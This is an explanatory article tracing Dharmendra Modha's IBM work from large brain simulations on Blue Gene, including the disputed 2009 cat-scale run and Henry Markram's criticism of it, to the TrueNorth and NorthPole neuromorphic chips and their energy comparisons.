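# Dharmendra Modha's shift from large-scale brain simulation to brain-inspired chip design

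## What did Modha's team simulate, and was it a cat's brain?

Dharmendra Modha is a computer scientist who worked at IBM's Almaden research laboratory in California from 1997 to 2026. Modha writes in *About Me* that he founded IBM's brain-inspired computing project on 16 July 2004 and led it until he left in July 2026. His team first drew public attention by simulating very large networks of model nerve cells on supercomputers. It later designed the chips Golden Gate, TrueNorth (2014) and NorthPole (2023). TrueNorth followed biology less closely than the simulations had, and NorthPole followed it less closely than TrueNorth.

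In 2009, IBM announced the team's best-known simulation, a network with about as many nerve cells and connections as a cat's cerebral cortex, the thin outer sheet of the brain where much of a mammal's higher processing happens. Within days, a prominent neuroscientist called the announcement a scam. The team had not simulated a cat's brain, as Modha said at the time, but much of the news coverage left that out.

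A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. When its input passes a threshold, it fires, sending a brief pulse (a spike) to the next neurons. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, that sets how much a spike in one neuron affects the next. Weights change with experience, and most brain researchers think learning and memory depend on those changes. In a simulation, a spiking neuron is a small set of equations that adds up input and emits a spike when the total reaches the threshold.

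Nearly every computer follows the von Neumann architecture, in which memory and processor are separate and data must move between them. A brain does not separate the two, because the synapse that stores a weight also applies it. Cortex has thousands of synapses for every neuron, so when a conventional machine simulates it, most of the work is fetching synapse data from memory, changing it and putting it back.

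### How the simulator worked

Modha's team ran its simulation software, C2, on Blue Gene, a family of IBM supercomputers that link many thousands of processors through a fast network. Each processor has its own share of the memory. *FAQs and Summary* (Modha, 2007) describes C2's main loop. Simulated time advances in small steps, initially of one millisecond. At each step, C2 updates every neuron and checks whether it has fired. When a neuron fires, C2 creates an event for each of its incoming and outgoing synapses. C2 updates a synapse only when an event reaches it, and then, where necessary, updates the neuron that the synapse feeds.

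Programmers call the neurons in such a scheme clock-driven and the synapses event-driven. If neurons fire about once a second, the simulation updates each synapse only about twice a second, once for each neuron it connects, instead of a thousand times.

A neuron's spike has to reach its incoming synapses because of the learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if the order is reversed, so C2 has to track when both neurons fire.

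Each processor simulated a share of the neurons and synapses. Spikes travelled between processors as messages, which C2 bundled together to reduce their number. These spikes took effect after a delay of 1 to 20 milliseconds, to imitate the time a pulse takes to run along a nerve fibre. All the processors then waited for one another before starting the next step. Modha pointed out that nothing in the cortex waits like that. He described C2 as one abstraction of the cortex suited to the machines then available, and he left open what kind of computer would mimic a brain.

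Modha calculated the load for a rat-sized network of 56 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each, or 448 billion synapses in total. If every neuron fired once a second, the machine would have to deliver 448 billion spikes and make 896 billion synapse updates every second, compared with only about 55 billion neuron updates. To keep close to real time on the Blue Gene of 2007, the team could use no more than 16 bytes of storage per synapse, 175 arithmetic operations per synapse per second and 66 bytes per spike message. Synapses accounted for most of the storage, computation and communication.

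### From part of a mouse to a cat

IBM researchers had simulated 512 neurons in 1956. Modha (2007) reported that his team's first network had eight million, 40% of the size of a mouse's cortex, and needed ten seconds to simulate one second of activity. The team later simulated larger networks as it used larger computers, which Modha (2009) described in *Archives for 2009* when he announced the largest simulation.

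| Scale and date | Machine | Processors | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of mouse, December 2006 | Blue Gene/L, IBM Almaden | 4,096 | 1 TB | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 times |
| Rat, April 2007 | Blue Gene/L, IBM Watson | 32,768 | 8 TB | 55 million | 442 billion | about 10 times |
| 1% of human, March 2009 | Blue Gene/P, "Shaheen" | 32,768 | 32 TB | 200 million | 2 trillion | 100 to 1,000 times |
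| Cat, announced November 2009 | Blue Gene/P, "Dawn", Lawrence Livermore | 147,456 | 144 TB | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 100 to 1,000 times |

Most of the other columns follow from the memory column. Dawn's 144 terabytes, divided among 8.87 trillion synapses, come to about 16 bytes each, enough to store four ordinary numbers. The same division for the earlier runs gives about 20, 18 and 16 bytes. In effect, the team filled each machine's memory and named the simulation after the animal whose cortex was closest in size. A cat's cortex has almost a billion neurons and a little over six trillion synapses, so Dawn could hold a simulation larger than a cat's cortex.

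The published figures for the cat-scale work don't agree at first sight. IBM's headline was one billion neurons and ten trillion synapses. The paper behind it, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan, Steven Esser, Horst Simon and Modha, describes two networks. One had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, with wiring that followed measurements of real cortex. The other had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, with wiring drawn from simple probabilities. The headline rounds both to the nearest power of ten, as the paper's subtitle does. (Modha's announcement also gives 8.61 trillion synapses for the larger network, a small mismatch that changes nothing.)

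Modha also gave two figures for the simulation's speed, 1/83 of real time in one place and 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time in another. The first is per hertz of average firing rate, so at one spike per neuron per second, a simulated second on Dawn took 83 seconds. The team had already used this convention for the rat simulation, for which Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, gave nine seconds of computing per simulated second for each hertz. If computing time rises in proportion to firing rate, average rates from a little over one to about twelve spikes a second would cover the whole range from 100 to 1,000. Part of the slowdown since the rat simulation came from using shorter time steps, a tenth of a millisecond each, which required ten times as many neuron updates.

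### What the model contained and what it did

C2 modelled each neuron as a single point that summed its inputs, fired, and adapted its firing rate under steady input. It left out dendrites, the branching fibres that do some of a real neuron's processing. It modelled synapses in more detail, imitating four major types of channel found in cortex and giving each synapse its own weight, which could change.

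The simulation linked the cortex to the thalamus, which relays most of the signals that reach the cortex. Much of the wiring followed the most detailed study then available of the circuitry in cat cortex. It reproduced how often one type of cell connects to another, not the connections of any particular cat. The team had not yet divided the simulated cortex into areas such as vision or movement, or added the long fibres that join them.

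In one demonstration, the researchers fed the network a pattern shaped like the IBM logo and watched activity ripple through the layers and regions of the simulated cortex. Modha reported that the way this activity spread over space and time closely resembled recordings from real brains, but he warned that the network was not learning the logo. The network also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep or quiet waking, and produced rhythms in the alpha and gamma bands recorded in mammals.

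These results are modest as neuroscience. The wiring was based on measurements of cortex, so activity was likely to follow an at least partly familiar route. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* was more critical, saying that large simulations of this kind looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like anything a cat does, because they had no senses and no way to move. They also lacked the cerebellum, which organises movement, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

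Modha did not claim that his simulations were capable of cognition. He wrote that his rat-scale simulation did not sniff cheese and his cat-scale simulation did not chase the rat. Neuroscientists did not know how to wire up a thinking system, and he offered C2 as a tool for investigating how. Its main advantage was that a researcher could record every neuron in the model at once, which nobody can do in an animal.

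Modha predicted that a near real-time simulation at human scale might be possible by 2019, on a machine with four petabytes of memory and a speed of one exaflop, or a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. These figures can be roughly reconstructed from the cat-scale simulation. Its network was about 4.5% of the size of a human cortex, so a full one needs some 22 times the memory, or 3.2 petabytes. Dawn ran at half a petaflop. Multiplying that by 22 for size and by 83 for speed gives a little over 900 petaflops, or 0.9 exaflops. In 2007, Modha had extrapolated from the rat simulation and estimated that 36.8 petaflops would be needed. The estimate had grown about 25-fold in two years, presumably because the model had become more detailed and used shorter time steps.

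The forecast was too early. *CORTEX* (2024), which describes a brain simulator for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, states that nobody had yet run a human-scale simulation of cortex, cerebellum and thalamus together. That is a wider target than Modha's, but the largest cortex-only model it lists had five billion neurons, compared with the roughly 22 billion that Modha counted in a human cortex.

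Modha's team passed 100 trillion synapses, roughly the number in an adult human brain, in 2012, using a later simulator called Compass. Wong, Preissl and colleagues report in *10^14* that this run was 1,542 times slower than real time and simulated a chip design instead of a cortex. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator at that scale, seven years after the date Modha had named.

### Markram's letter

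On 23 November 2009, five days after the announcement, the neuroscientist Henry Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and sent copies to reporters. Markram worked at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland. He had become known for discovering spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the learning rule that C2 used.

Markram was also a competitor, which doesn't make him wrong but does mean he wasn't neutral. He led Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail, which began in 2005 as a joint venture with IBM to show off Blue Gene. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, relations soured when Modha started a rival simulation project inside IBM.

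Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) quotes his first objection, that the neurons were mere points, without branches or detailed ion channels (the pores that carry electric current across a cell's membrane), and so were missing 99.999% of the brain. The description is fair, but the percentage has no obvious basis. Modha's announcement had openly described the neurons as "single-compartment" and "phenomenological", the technical terms for a point that copies a cell's behaviour without its machinery. Two years earlier, Modha had answered no to the question of whether the rat-scale model was a rat brain, and had added that biophysical realism was not the aim.

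The main disagreement was over whether the missing detail matters, and nobody could settle it in 2009. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) that the field had no basic theory of which parts of a brain make it work as a brain. He said Markram was betting on the detailed neuron, but the answer might lie in something smaller still. A simple model may leave out something essential, while a detailed one needs a nearly endless list of facts, many of them unknown, and has to be much smaller. According to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, Blue Brain's first major result covered about 31,000 cells and 37 million synapses, in a piece of rat brain the size of a grain of sand. The larger of Modha's two networks had about 50,000 times as many neurons.

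Markram's next complaint, the weakest part of his letter, was that the work was trivial. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) quotes him as writing that simulating a billion interacting points is no big deal with a big enough computer. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* reports that he added that his own group could do the same "immediately".

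Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other neural simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes. He was impressed that C2 had kept the workload even across processors to within 0.3%. Chandler had little reason to flatter IBM, since his group was a subcontractor to HP and HRL, which were competing with IBM for the same military research money.

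The later history of NEST, a widely used and freely available simulator, also suggests that not just anyone could have run a simulation of C2's size right away. In *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, Helias, Kunkel and colleagues (2012) describe the work it took to bring NEST to the K computer in Japan, which had nearly ten times Dawn's memory. They reached about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses in the hardest case, random wiring, and only later work with NEST matched C2's numbers. The comparison is rough because NEST is a general-purpose tool and C2 was a specialised one.

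Helias and colleagues also object that IBM had not released C2 or its source code, and that the published descriptions left out details needed to rebuild it. Other neuroscientists could therefore neither use the simulator nor fully check it, which weakens the 2009 paper more than most of Markram's objections do. Helias and colleagues still credit the team with important technical advances.

Markram also denied that the run was a record, and he had a point about the neuron count. Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist known for compact neuron models, had already simulated 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses, the scale of a whole human brain. According to acamedia.info, one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, more than four million times slower than real time, and the synapses could not learn. At 16 bytes each, a quadrillion synapses would fill 16 petabytes, far more than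 27 processors of that period could have held, so Izhikevich's program can't have stored them one by one. C2 stored its synapses and changed them as it ran, so which run counts as larger depends on whether a synapse has to be able to learn.

Markram was shocked that the paper had won the Gordon Bell Prize, but that award recognises achievement in high-performance computing, and its judges don't assess neuroscience. Vu (2009) notes in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* that the team won in a special category for innovative techniques that bring new levels of performance to a real application. The choice is easy to defend by that standard.

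According to the letter, the simulation was light years from a cat's brain and not even close to an ant's in complexity. Modha had already conceded the first point with his joke about the rat. The ant criticism applied equally to every other brain model of the day, including Blue Brain's. Chandler said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet built a synthetic nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons.

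The remaining accusation, "mass deception of the public", is not true of the paper, which is about scale and computing performance and has the word "cortical" in its subtitle. Modha seems to have been careful in person too. IEEE Spectrum reports that he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying that it was a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain.

The publicity overstated the result. Berkeley Lab, Simon's employer, announced the first "near real-time" simulation of "a brain containing 1 billion spiking neurons", and IBM also used the phrase "near real-time", but each simulated second took between a minute and a half and seventeen minutes. Modha's careful answers appeared on the same page as the ambition to engineer the mind by reverse-engineering the brain, and a paper title that was bound to put cats in the headlines. Discover wrote that the simulation had "more brainpower than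 a cat". Even Scientific American's article on building brains, which explained the gap between the two models with some care, opened its account of the quarrel by saying that Modha's team had written a program that simulated a cat brain.

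## Why did the work move from simulating cortex to designing chips?

Modha's team was already working towards a chip when it ran the cat-scale simulation. In April 2008, DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited proposals for a programme called SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). Neuromorphic hardware is inspired by the nervous system. In *SyNAPSE*, Modha (2008) quotes DARPA's view that programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex, real-world environments. DARPA wanted electronics that could grow to the scale of a brain, and it listed simulation as one of four areas of work, alongside hardware, architecture and environment.

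IBM won its first SyNAPSE grant, worth $4.9 million, in November 2008, a year before the cat-scale announcement. *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future* (2008) describes the plan for the next nine months to demonstrate tiny, low-power devices that behaved like synapses and to uncover the brain's working circuits. One of IBM's five university partners announced the project under the title *Researchers to Develop Brain-Based Computer Chip*.

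In its press release about the cat-scale simulation, IBM (2009) also announced another $16.1 million from DARPA for a phase of research aimed at a prototype chip. Modha described the simulation that day as equivalent to 1,000 chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. The totals, 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, are exactly IBM's headline figures for the run. He added that C2 would help guide the chip's design, because researchers could replace its simulated biological neurons and synapses with models of hardware ones and compare the alternatives.

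The change was gradual and mainly in what the team simulated. In 2009, the C2 simulator modeled cortex by default and could optionally model hardware. By April 2011, a DARPA statement quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *DARPA Developing Brain Modeled Machines* (2011) described SyNAPSE's simulations as being "of hardware function". In 2012, IBM presented Compass, the simulator it had written for its own chip design.

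### The prototypes of 2011

In August 2011, IBM announced two prototype chips and about $21 million of further DARPA funding, which brought the agency's total to some $42 million (IBM, 2011). Each chip had 256 neurons, slightly fewer than a roundworm has. One had 262,144 synapses that researchers could program, and the other had 65,536 synapses that could learn.

Both chips stored their synapses in a grid right beside the neurons to address the main problem in the simulations, which was moving synapse data between memory and processor. Rajit Manohar, a Cornell engineer on the project, explained in Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember* that a neuron changes only its own state, so the circuit that does the computing can sit very close to the circuit that stores the result.

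IBM planned to build larger systems by repeating this unit many times. In *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain*, Piore traces the idea to experiments by Mriganka Sur, a neuroscientist at MIT. Sur rewired newborn ferrets so that the nerves from their eyes led to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see as adults. Modha concluded that the cortex might use one basic circuit everywhere, in which case an engineer who had that circuit would only need to copy it. The chips don't test this hypothesis, and their grid of 256 neurons is a convenient size for circuit design and isn't based on measurements of the brain.

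The prototypes were also more conventional than IBM had expected. In its 2009 press release, the company anticipated partly analog circuits and synapses made with phase change memory or magnetic tunnel junctions, two newer ways of storing data. The 2011 chips were fully digital, with synapses in ordinary transistor memory. "A bit is a bit is a bit," Modha told Popular Science. He thought the architecture mattered more than the storage device.

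Digital circuits also allowed a chip to match its software model exactly, so any program that worked in the simulator would work the same way on the chip. According to a paper abstract reproduced by Modha (2013), the chip with programmable synapses achieved this match, measured 4.2 square millimetres and used 45 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike.

The chips could play Pong, recognise handwritten digits and steer a robot through a virtual environment. Piore points out that other engineers had done far more impressive things with machine learning on ordinary computers. The prototypes showed that the design worked in silicon but gave little sign of what a larger version would be good for.

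### What Compass simulated

Compass simulated the neurosynaptic core, the basic unit of IBM's planned TrueNorth chip. Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) describe a core as a grid in which 256 input lines, called axons, cross the lines that feed 256 neurons. Each of the 65,536 crossings is a synapse that is either on or off.

The core works in steps of one millisecond. At each step, it checks every axon for a spike that is due and delivers any it finds to each neuron whose crossing with that axon is on. The neuron adds to its total a weight that depends on the type of axon. Each neuron then leaks a little of its total, and fires if the total is above its threshold. Spikes are the only signals that enter or leave a core, and each new one travels to a single axon, on the same core or another, where it waits for a later step.

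Preissl and colleagues write that Compass "differs completely" from C2. C2 organised its data around individual synapses, while Compass organised its data around cores and reduced the synapse to a single bit. Compass also used neuron equations that would need little hardware to implement, and it kept its wiring within the chip's limits. Little of C2 seems to have survived, despite Modha's hope that it would guide the design. The main lesson of the cortical simulations, that synapses use most of the resources, probably did carry over, because each synapse in the neurosynaptic core needs very few.

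Because the Compass simulator matched the chip exactly, the team was able to use it to check that the chip design was correct, estimate its power use, compare ways of connecting the cores, and develop applications such as character recognition and robot navigation. Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, recalls that his colleagues were writing applications long before the first TrueNorth chips arrived from the factory. Before manufacture, he offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who could find a bug in the design, but nobody found one.

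Compass also ran at very large scale. In *10^14*, Modha (2012) reports two runs on Blue Gene/Q machines, the second on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

| | C2, cat-scale, 2009 | Compass, April 2012 | Compass, October 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 147,456 | 262,144 | 1,572,864 |
| Memory | 144 TB | 256 TB | 1.5 PB |
| Neurosynaptic cores | none | 256 million | 2.084 billion |
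| Neurons | 1.6 billion | 65 billion | 530 billion |
| Synapses | 8.87 trillion | 16 trillion | 137 trillion |
| Synapses per neuron | about 5,500 | 256 | 256 |
| Slower than real time | 100 to 1,000 times | 388 times | 1,542 times |

The neuron and synapse totals for the Compass runs follow from the design of the core. On Sequoia, 2.084 billion cores with 256 neurons and 65,536 synapses each make about 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. Each neuron has 256 synapses because each core has 256 axons. The cat-scale run used about 5,500 synapses per neuron, a figure that came from measurements of real cortex.

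The simulations had so few synapses per neuron that comparisons with a brain depend heavily on whether one counts neurons or synapses. Preissl and colleagues note that the April run had three times as many neurons as a human cortex but only 8% as many synapses. DARPA's eventual target was 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or 10,000 synapses per neuron. The Sequoia run passed the synapse target, but only by using 53 times the target number of neurons.

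Simplifying the synapse also made the Sequoia run possible. At the 16 bytes per synapse used in C2, 137 trillion synapses would have needed 2.2 petabytes of memory, and Sequoia had only 1.5. Wong and colleagues simulated only 500 steps, or half a second of activity, which at that speed takes about 13 minutes.

The team still drew on brain anatomy, dividing the simulated cores into 77 regions and connecting them according to a map of long-distance pathways in the macaque monkey's brain. Preissl and colleagues did this for an engineering reason, explaining that such rich wiring tests how well the simulator handles computation and communication. They state that their goal was "not to use Compass to model the brain" but to approximate brain-like function before demonstrating it on hardware.

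When Modha announced the Sequoia run, he wrote, "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." The team had simulated a computing architecture at a scale inspired by the number of synapses in a human brain, and had simplified the biology to get the most function for the least power, chip area and delay. Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012) repeated this clarification but still called the run "the most powerful brain simulation ever".

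### Modha's reasons

Modha gave several reasons for building chips, some more convincing than others. One was that neuroscience had no method for building a thinking system, as he conceded when he announced the cat-scale simulation.

His stated aim at the time was still to reverse-engineer the brain. A year earlier, in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program*, Modha (2008) had called this perhaps the cheapest and quickest way to build computers as robust and versatile as the mind. By December 2011 his stated aim was narrower. In Scientific American's *A Chip that Thinks Like a Brain*, he said he was not trying to create a brain and called the chip "a universal substrate" for a wide range of applications.

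Ignorance about the brain can't by itself explain the move to chips, because neuroscientists knew no more in 2007, when the team was simulating a rat-sized cortex. In 2008, Modha listed the maturity of neuroscience among his reasons for starting to build, because there was now enough data to form hypotheses about how the brain works. Researchers can have enough data for hypotheses and still not know how the brain works, but those with many untested hypotheses would usually prefer software, which is much easier to change than a chip.

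The lack of a recipe does help explain why the chip was not a copy of cortex. Preissl and colleagues write that detailed neurons and three-dimensional wiring were not feasible with the chip technology of the day, so designers had to turn from "neuroscientific richness that is sufficient to mathematical primitives that are necessary". Nobody knew which primitives were necessary, so the neurosynaptic core was partly a guess, shaped by what IBM could manufacture.

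Modha also thought that trying to build a chip would move the research forward. "The very process of building will bring us face-to-face with the unknowns," he wrote in 2008. He was grateful to DARPA for its metrics as well as its money, and in 2014 he still called both, along with its mandate, "absolutely vital".

The history of the project fits this account fairly well. The cortical simulations had no natural end point, while the chip project had a series of deliverables and a demanding long-term goal. IBM wanted a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt of power and fit in less than two litres.

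The plan to build chips and the money for it arrived together. DARPA was paying for new electronics, and a proposal for cortical simulation alone would have had little chance. It is therefore hard to tell how far Modha chose chips because they gave the project direction, and how far because DARPA would fund them. He joined willingly, since Piore describes the programme as a dream come true for him. Still, the grant explains the timing better than anything Modha said about the brain, which had been just as true before 2008.

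### The energy argument

Modha's best argument was about energy. In 2014 he wrote that a computer able to run the Sequoia simulation in real time would need 12 gigawatts, while a human brain needs 20 watts. *Highlights* (2012), from TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers, gives Sequoia's power consumption as 7.89 megawatts. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, and multiplying the two figures gives 12.2 gigawatts. That is about 600 million times a brain's power, within the range of a million to a billion that DARPA had given in 2008.

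The calculation assumes that 1,542 Sequoias could share one simulation and finish it 1,542 times faster. Wong and colleagues found that adding processors sped up a simulation of fixed size, but they varied the number of processors no more than fourfold. Over a range hundreds of times larger, communication between the machines would almost certainly slow them down, so the true figure for 2012 hardware would be higher. TOP500's power figure was also not measured during the simulation.

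The power estimate depends heavily on which simulation is used. At Sequoia's efficiency of 2,068 megaflops per watt, the one-exaflop machine that Modha forecast in 2009 for a human-scale cortex would draw about 480 megawatts, a twenty-fifth of the later estimate. Much of the difference comes from the size of the Compass network, which had more than 20 times as many neurons as a human cortex. Even the lower figure is 24 million times the power of a brain.

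A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses a task that suits the brain. Sequoia had to simulate a brain-like network, which a brain doesn't need to do. The 12-gigawatt figure is for running that sort of network on a computer unsuited to it. Sequoia would far outperform the brain at arithmetic. Modha accepted this, telling Scientific American that fast addition and subtraction would be very inefficient on a brain-like network, and that neither kind of machine could replace the other.

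That is a good reason to build a chip for anyone who wants to run such networks. Modha attributed the gap to the physical materials and the architecture, and his team worked on the architecture. The finished TrueNorth chip gives a rough idea of how much that could achieve. Each chip had 4,096 cores, so the Sequoia network would need about 509,000 chips. Modha hoped to run a rack of 4,096 chips on about four kilowatts, so the whole network would use around 500 kilowatts. That is about 24,000 times less than 12 gigawatts, but still 25,000 times more than a brain uses and far above IBM's one-kilowatt goal.

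The 12-gigawatt figure came too late to have caused the change, since it rests on a simulation from 2012. But energy had been part of the case from the beginning. In November 2008, IBM promised computers that would rival the brain's low power consumption, and DARPA had complained about inefficiency in its call before that.

Saving energy is only useful if the network performs a useful task. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading researcher on neural networks, told Piore that the hardware was useless without a learning algorithm, a rule for which connections to change and by how much. He compared building the hardware first to building a car engine before working out how to make an explosion and use its energy to turn the wheels. Modha's team replied that their chips would complement ordinary computers and save a great deal of energy, but this didn't address Hinton's question about what the chips would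 compute.

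## What did TrueNorth and NorthPole keep from the brain, and what did they drop?

TrueNorth, the chip IBM announced in August 2014, used spikes and placed memory beside computation, as the brain does, but it could not learn. NorthPole, which followed in 2023, also dropped the spikes. It mainly kept the idea of placing memory close to the circuits that use it.

### How a spike travels through TrueNorth

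TrueNorth has 4,096 copies of the neurosynaptic core that Compass simulated, for a total of about one million neurons and 256 million synapses. According to Modha, the team had committed to only 1,024 cores but quadrupled the number in November 2011. Samsung made the chip, which has 5.4 billion transistors, in a 28-nanometre process. The figure is a rough label for transistor size, and smaller transistors generally use less energy. The chip ran on about 70 milliwatts.

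Each core works as it did in Compass. When a spike arrives on an axon, the core reads that axon's row of 256 bits from its own memory to find the connected neurons. Those neurons update their totals, and any neuron that passes its threshold sends a spike to an axon on the same core or another.

One message can therefore serve 256 synapses, and the synapse data never leaves the core. Most of C2's work had been handling that kind of traffic. The tradeoff is that a TrueNorth neuron can directly reach at most 256 others, all on one core, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands of connections. To extend a neuron's reach, a programmer has to use other neurons as repeaters.

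TrueNorth's low power use depends on most of the chip being inactive at any moment. Modha gave its efficiency as 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, so at 70 milliwatts it performs about three billion a second. If every synapse received a spike at every step, the total would be 268 billion a second. In ordinary use, then, only about 1% of the synapses are active in any millisecond, and the rest use little power.

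IBM and Cornell researchers tested TrueNorth by having it find and identify people, cyclists and other objects in a video clip. Scientific American reported that the chip used 176,000 times less energy than a general-purpose processor simulating the same network, and processed each frame 100 times faster. This comparison has the same weakness as the 12-gigawatt estimate, because the ordinary processor had to simulate a spiking network. The gap would almost certainly have been much smaller if that processor had run a detection program designed for it.

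### Fitting trained networks to TrueNorth

One of the two 2011 prototypes (San Francisco and Golden Gate, according to EDACafe, 2019) had synapses that could learn, but TrueNorth's could not. Users had to train a network on another computer and load the finished weights. In 2014 Modha still hoped to add learning to a later generation of cores.

The training method came from deep learning and partly answered Hinton's question about what the chips would compute. In backpropagation, a program compares a network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This works only if a small change in a weight causes a small change in the output. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one.

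One way round the problem is to train an ordinary network and then replace each neuron with a spiking one whose firing rate represents the original neuron's output. Schegolev, Bastrakova and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, warn that this loses some accuracy and usually takes many time steps, which can cancel the energy savings expected from spikes. A neuron that signals by its number of spikes needs up to 15 steps to convey one of 16 levels, which an ordinary chip can send at once as a four-bit number.

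IBM's researchers instead adapted backpropagation to TrueNorth's constraints and used it to train convolutional networks, which recognise images by passing small filters across them. *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (2016) concludes that the differences between neuromorphic computing and deep learning "are not fundamental". The team had written TrueNorth's specification in 2011, a year before convolutional networks came back into favour, and the paper treats the chip's success with them as a sign that its design was flexible. That is fair, but the result also made spikes look less necessary. Convolutional networks were invented without spikes, so if running them is a spiking chip's best use, a chip without spikes might do it better.

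Modha (2016) published his colleagues' accounts of a 16-chip TrueNorth machine and how to program it, and by 2019 the team had a 64-chip system with 64 million neurons. At TrueNorth's launch, Modha had called it a computer that turned one stream of spikes into another, but Modha (2019), in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature*, presented it as a "neural network inference engine". Inference means running a network that has already been trained, which is all NorthPole does.

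### How NorthPole runs a network

NorthPole runs ordinary artificial neural networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result, a number called an activation, becomes an input to the next layer. The neurons don't build up a charge over several milliseconds until they reach a threshold.

*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip as built. NorthPole is made in a 12-nanometre process and has 22 billion transistors on 800 square millimetres. Its 256 cores are arranged in a 16-by-16 array and share 192 megabytes of memory, spread among them, for weights and intermediate results. Another 32 megabytes buffer inputs and outputs.

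Before the first run, another computer loads the weights and a schedule of operations onto the chip. After that, that computer needs only three commands: write an input, run the network and read the output. The schedule gives each core a piece of every layer. A core receives the weights for its piece, does the multiplications, exchanges partial sums with its neighbours and sends its results to the cores that need them for the next layer. Nothing leaves the chip until the last layer has finished.

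Four separate networks of wires carry this traffic. The designers compare one, which links neighbouring cores, to the brain's grey matter, where most connections are short. They compare another, which can carry activations between any two cores, to the long fibres of white matter. The remaining two deliver weights and programs, and have no counterpart in the brain, where each weight stays at its synapse.

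NorthPole follows a schedule fixed in advance. It performs the same operations in the same order whether a picture shows a cyclist or an empty road, whereas TrueNorth's activity rises and falls with the number of spikes. Fixed timing lets the software make sure that every number arrives just when a core needs it, so the cores never have to wait. But it also means that NorthPole doesn't save energy by skipping unnecessary work, such as multiplying by the many activations that are zero. Fabrizio Ottati, a chip engineer, explains in Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware* that skipping zeros is harder than it looks because a circuit has to read a number from memory to find out that it is zero, and reading it takes more energy than multiplying it.

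NorthPole saves energy on arithmetic by using whole numbers of eight, four or two bits, which can take 256, 16 or 4 values. Ottati cites estimates of 0.03 picojoules for adding two eight-bit integers and 0.9 for adding two 32-bit numbers with decimals. Smaller numbers also need less memory. Rounding the weights makes a network less accurate, so IBM retrains it on other machines with the rounding in place, which recovers most of the lost accuracy. NorthPole can't do this retraining itself because training adjusts weights by tiny amounts that would vanish in the rounding, and the designers left out the high-precision hardware that training needs.

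### The results in Science

*Neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time*, published in *Science* in October 2023, compares IBM's NorthPole chip with a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for neural networks, made in a similar 12-nanometre process. The main test was ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule and five times as many per transistor, and returned an answer in 1/22 of the time. The team reported similar results for Yolo-v4, a network that finds objects in images.

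A 12-nanometre GPU is a reasonable choice for judging the architecture alone, but it was old by 2023. Neural Loop gives the paper's figures for two newer Nvidia GPUs running the same neural network.

| Chip | Power | Images per second | Images per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 30,814 | 80 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 81,292 | 116 |
| NorthPole | 74 W | 42,460 | 571 |

NorthPole's energy advantage falls from 25 times to five against Nvidia's H100, which uses a far more advanced 4-nanometre process. The H100 also classifies nearly twice as many images per second as NorthPole. Both GPUs can train networks and run almost any other program, and that flexibility uses some of their energy.

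The researchers required every chip in the comparison to reach state-of-the-art accuracy, so that none could look efficient by giving worse answers. Akopyan (2024), who led the chip design team, says in a talk with the same title as the paper that the comparative figures came from published papers, the manufacturers and third parties. The 700 watts listed for the H100 looks like its rated maximum, not a measurement. If so, the H100 may be somewhat more efficient than the table shows.

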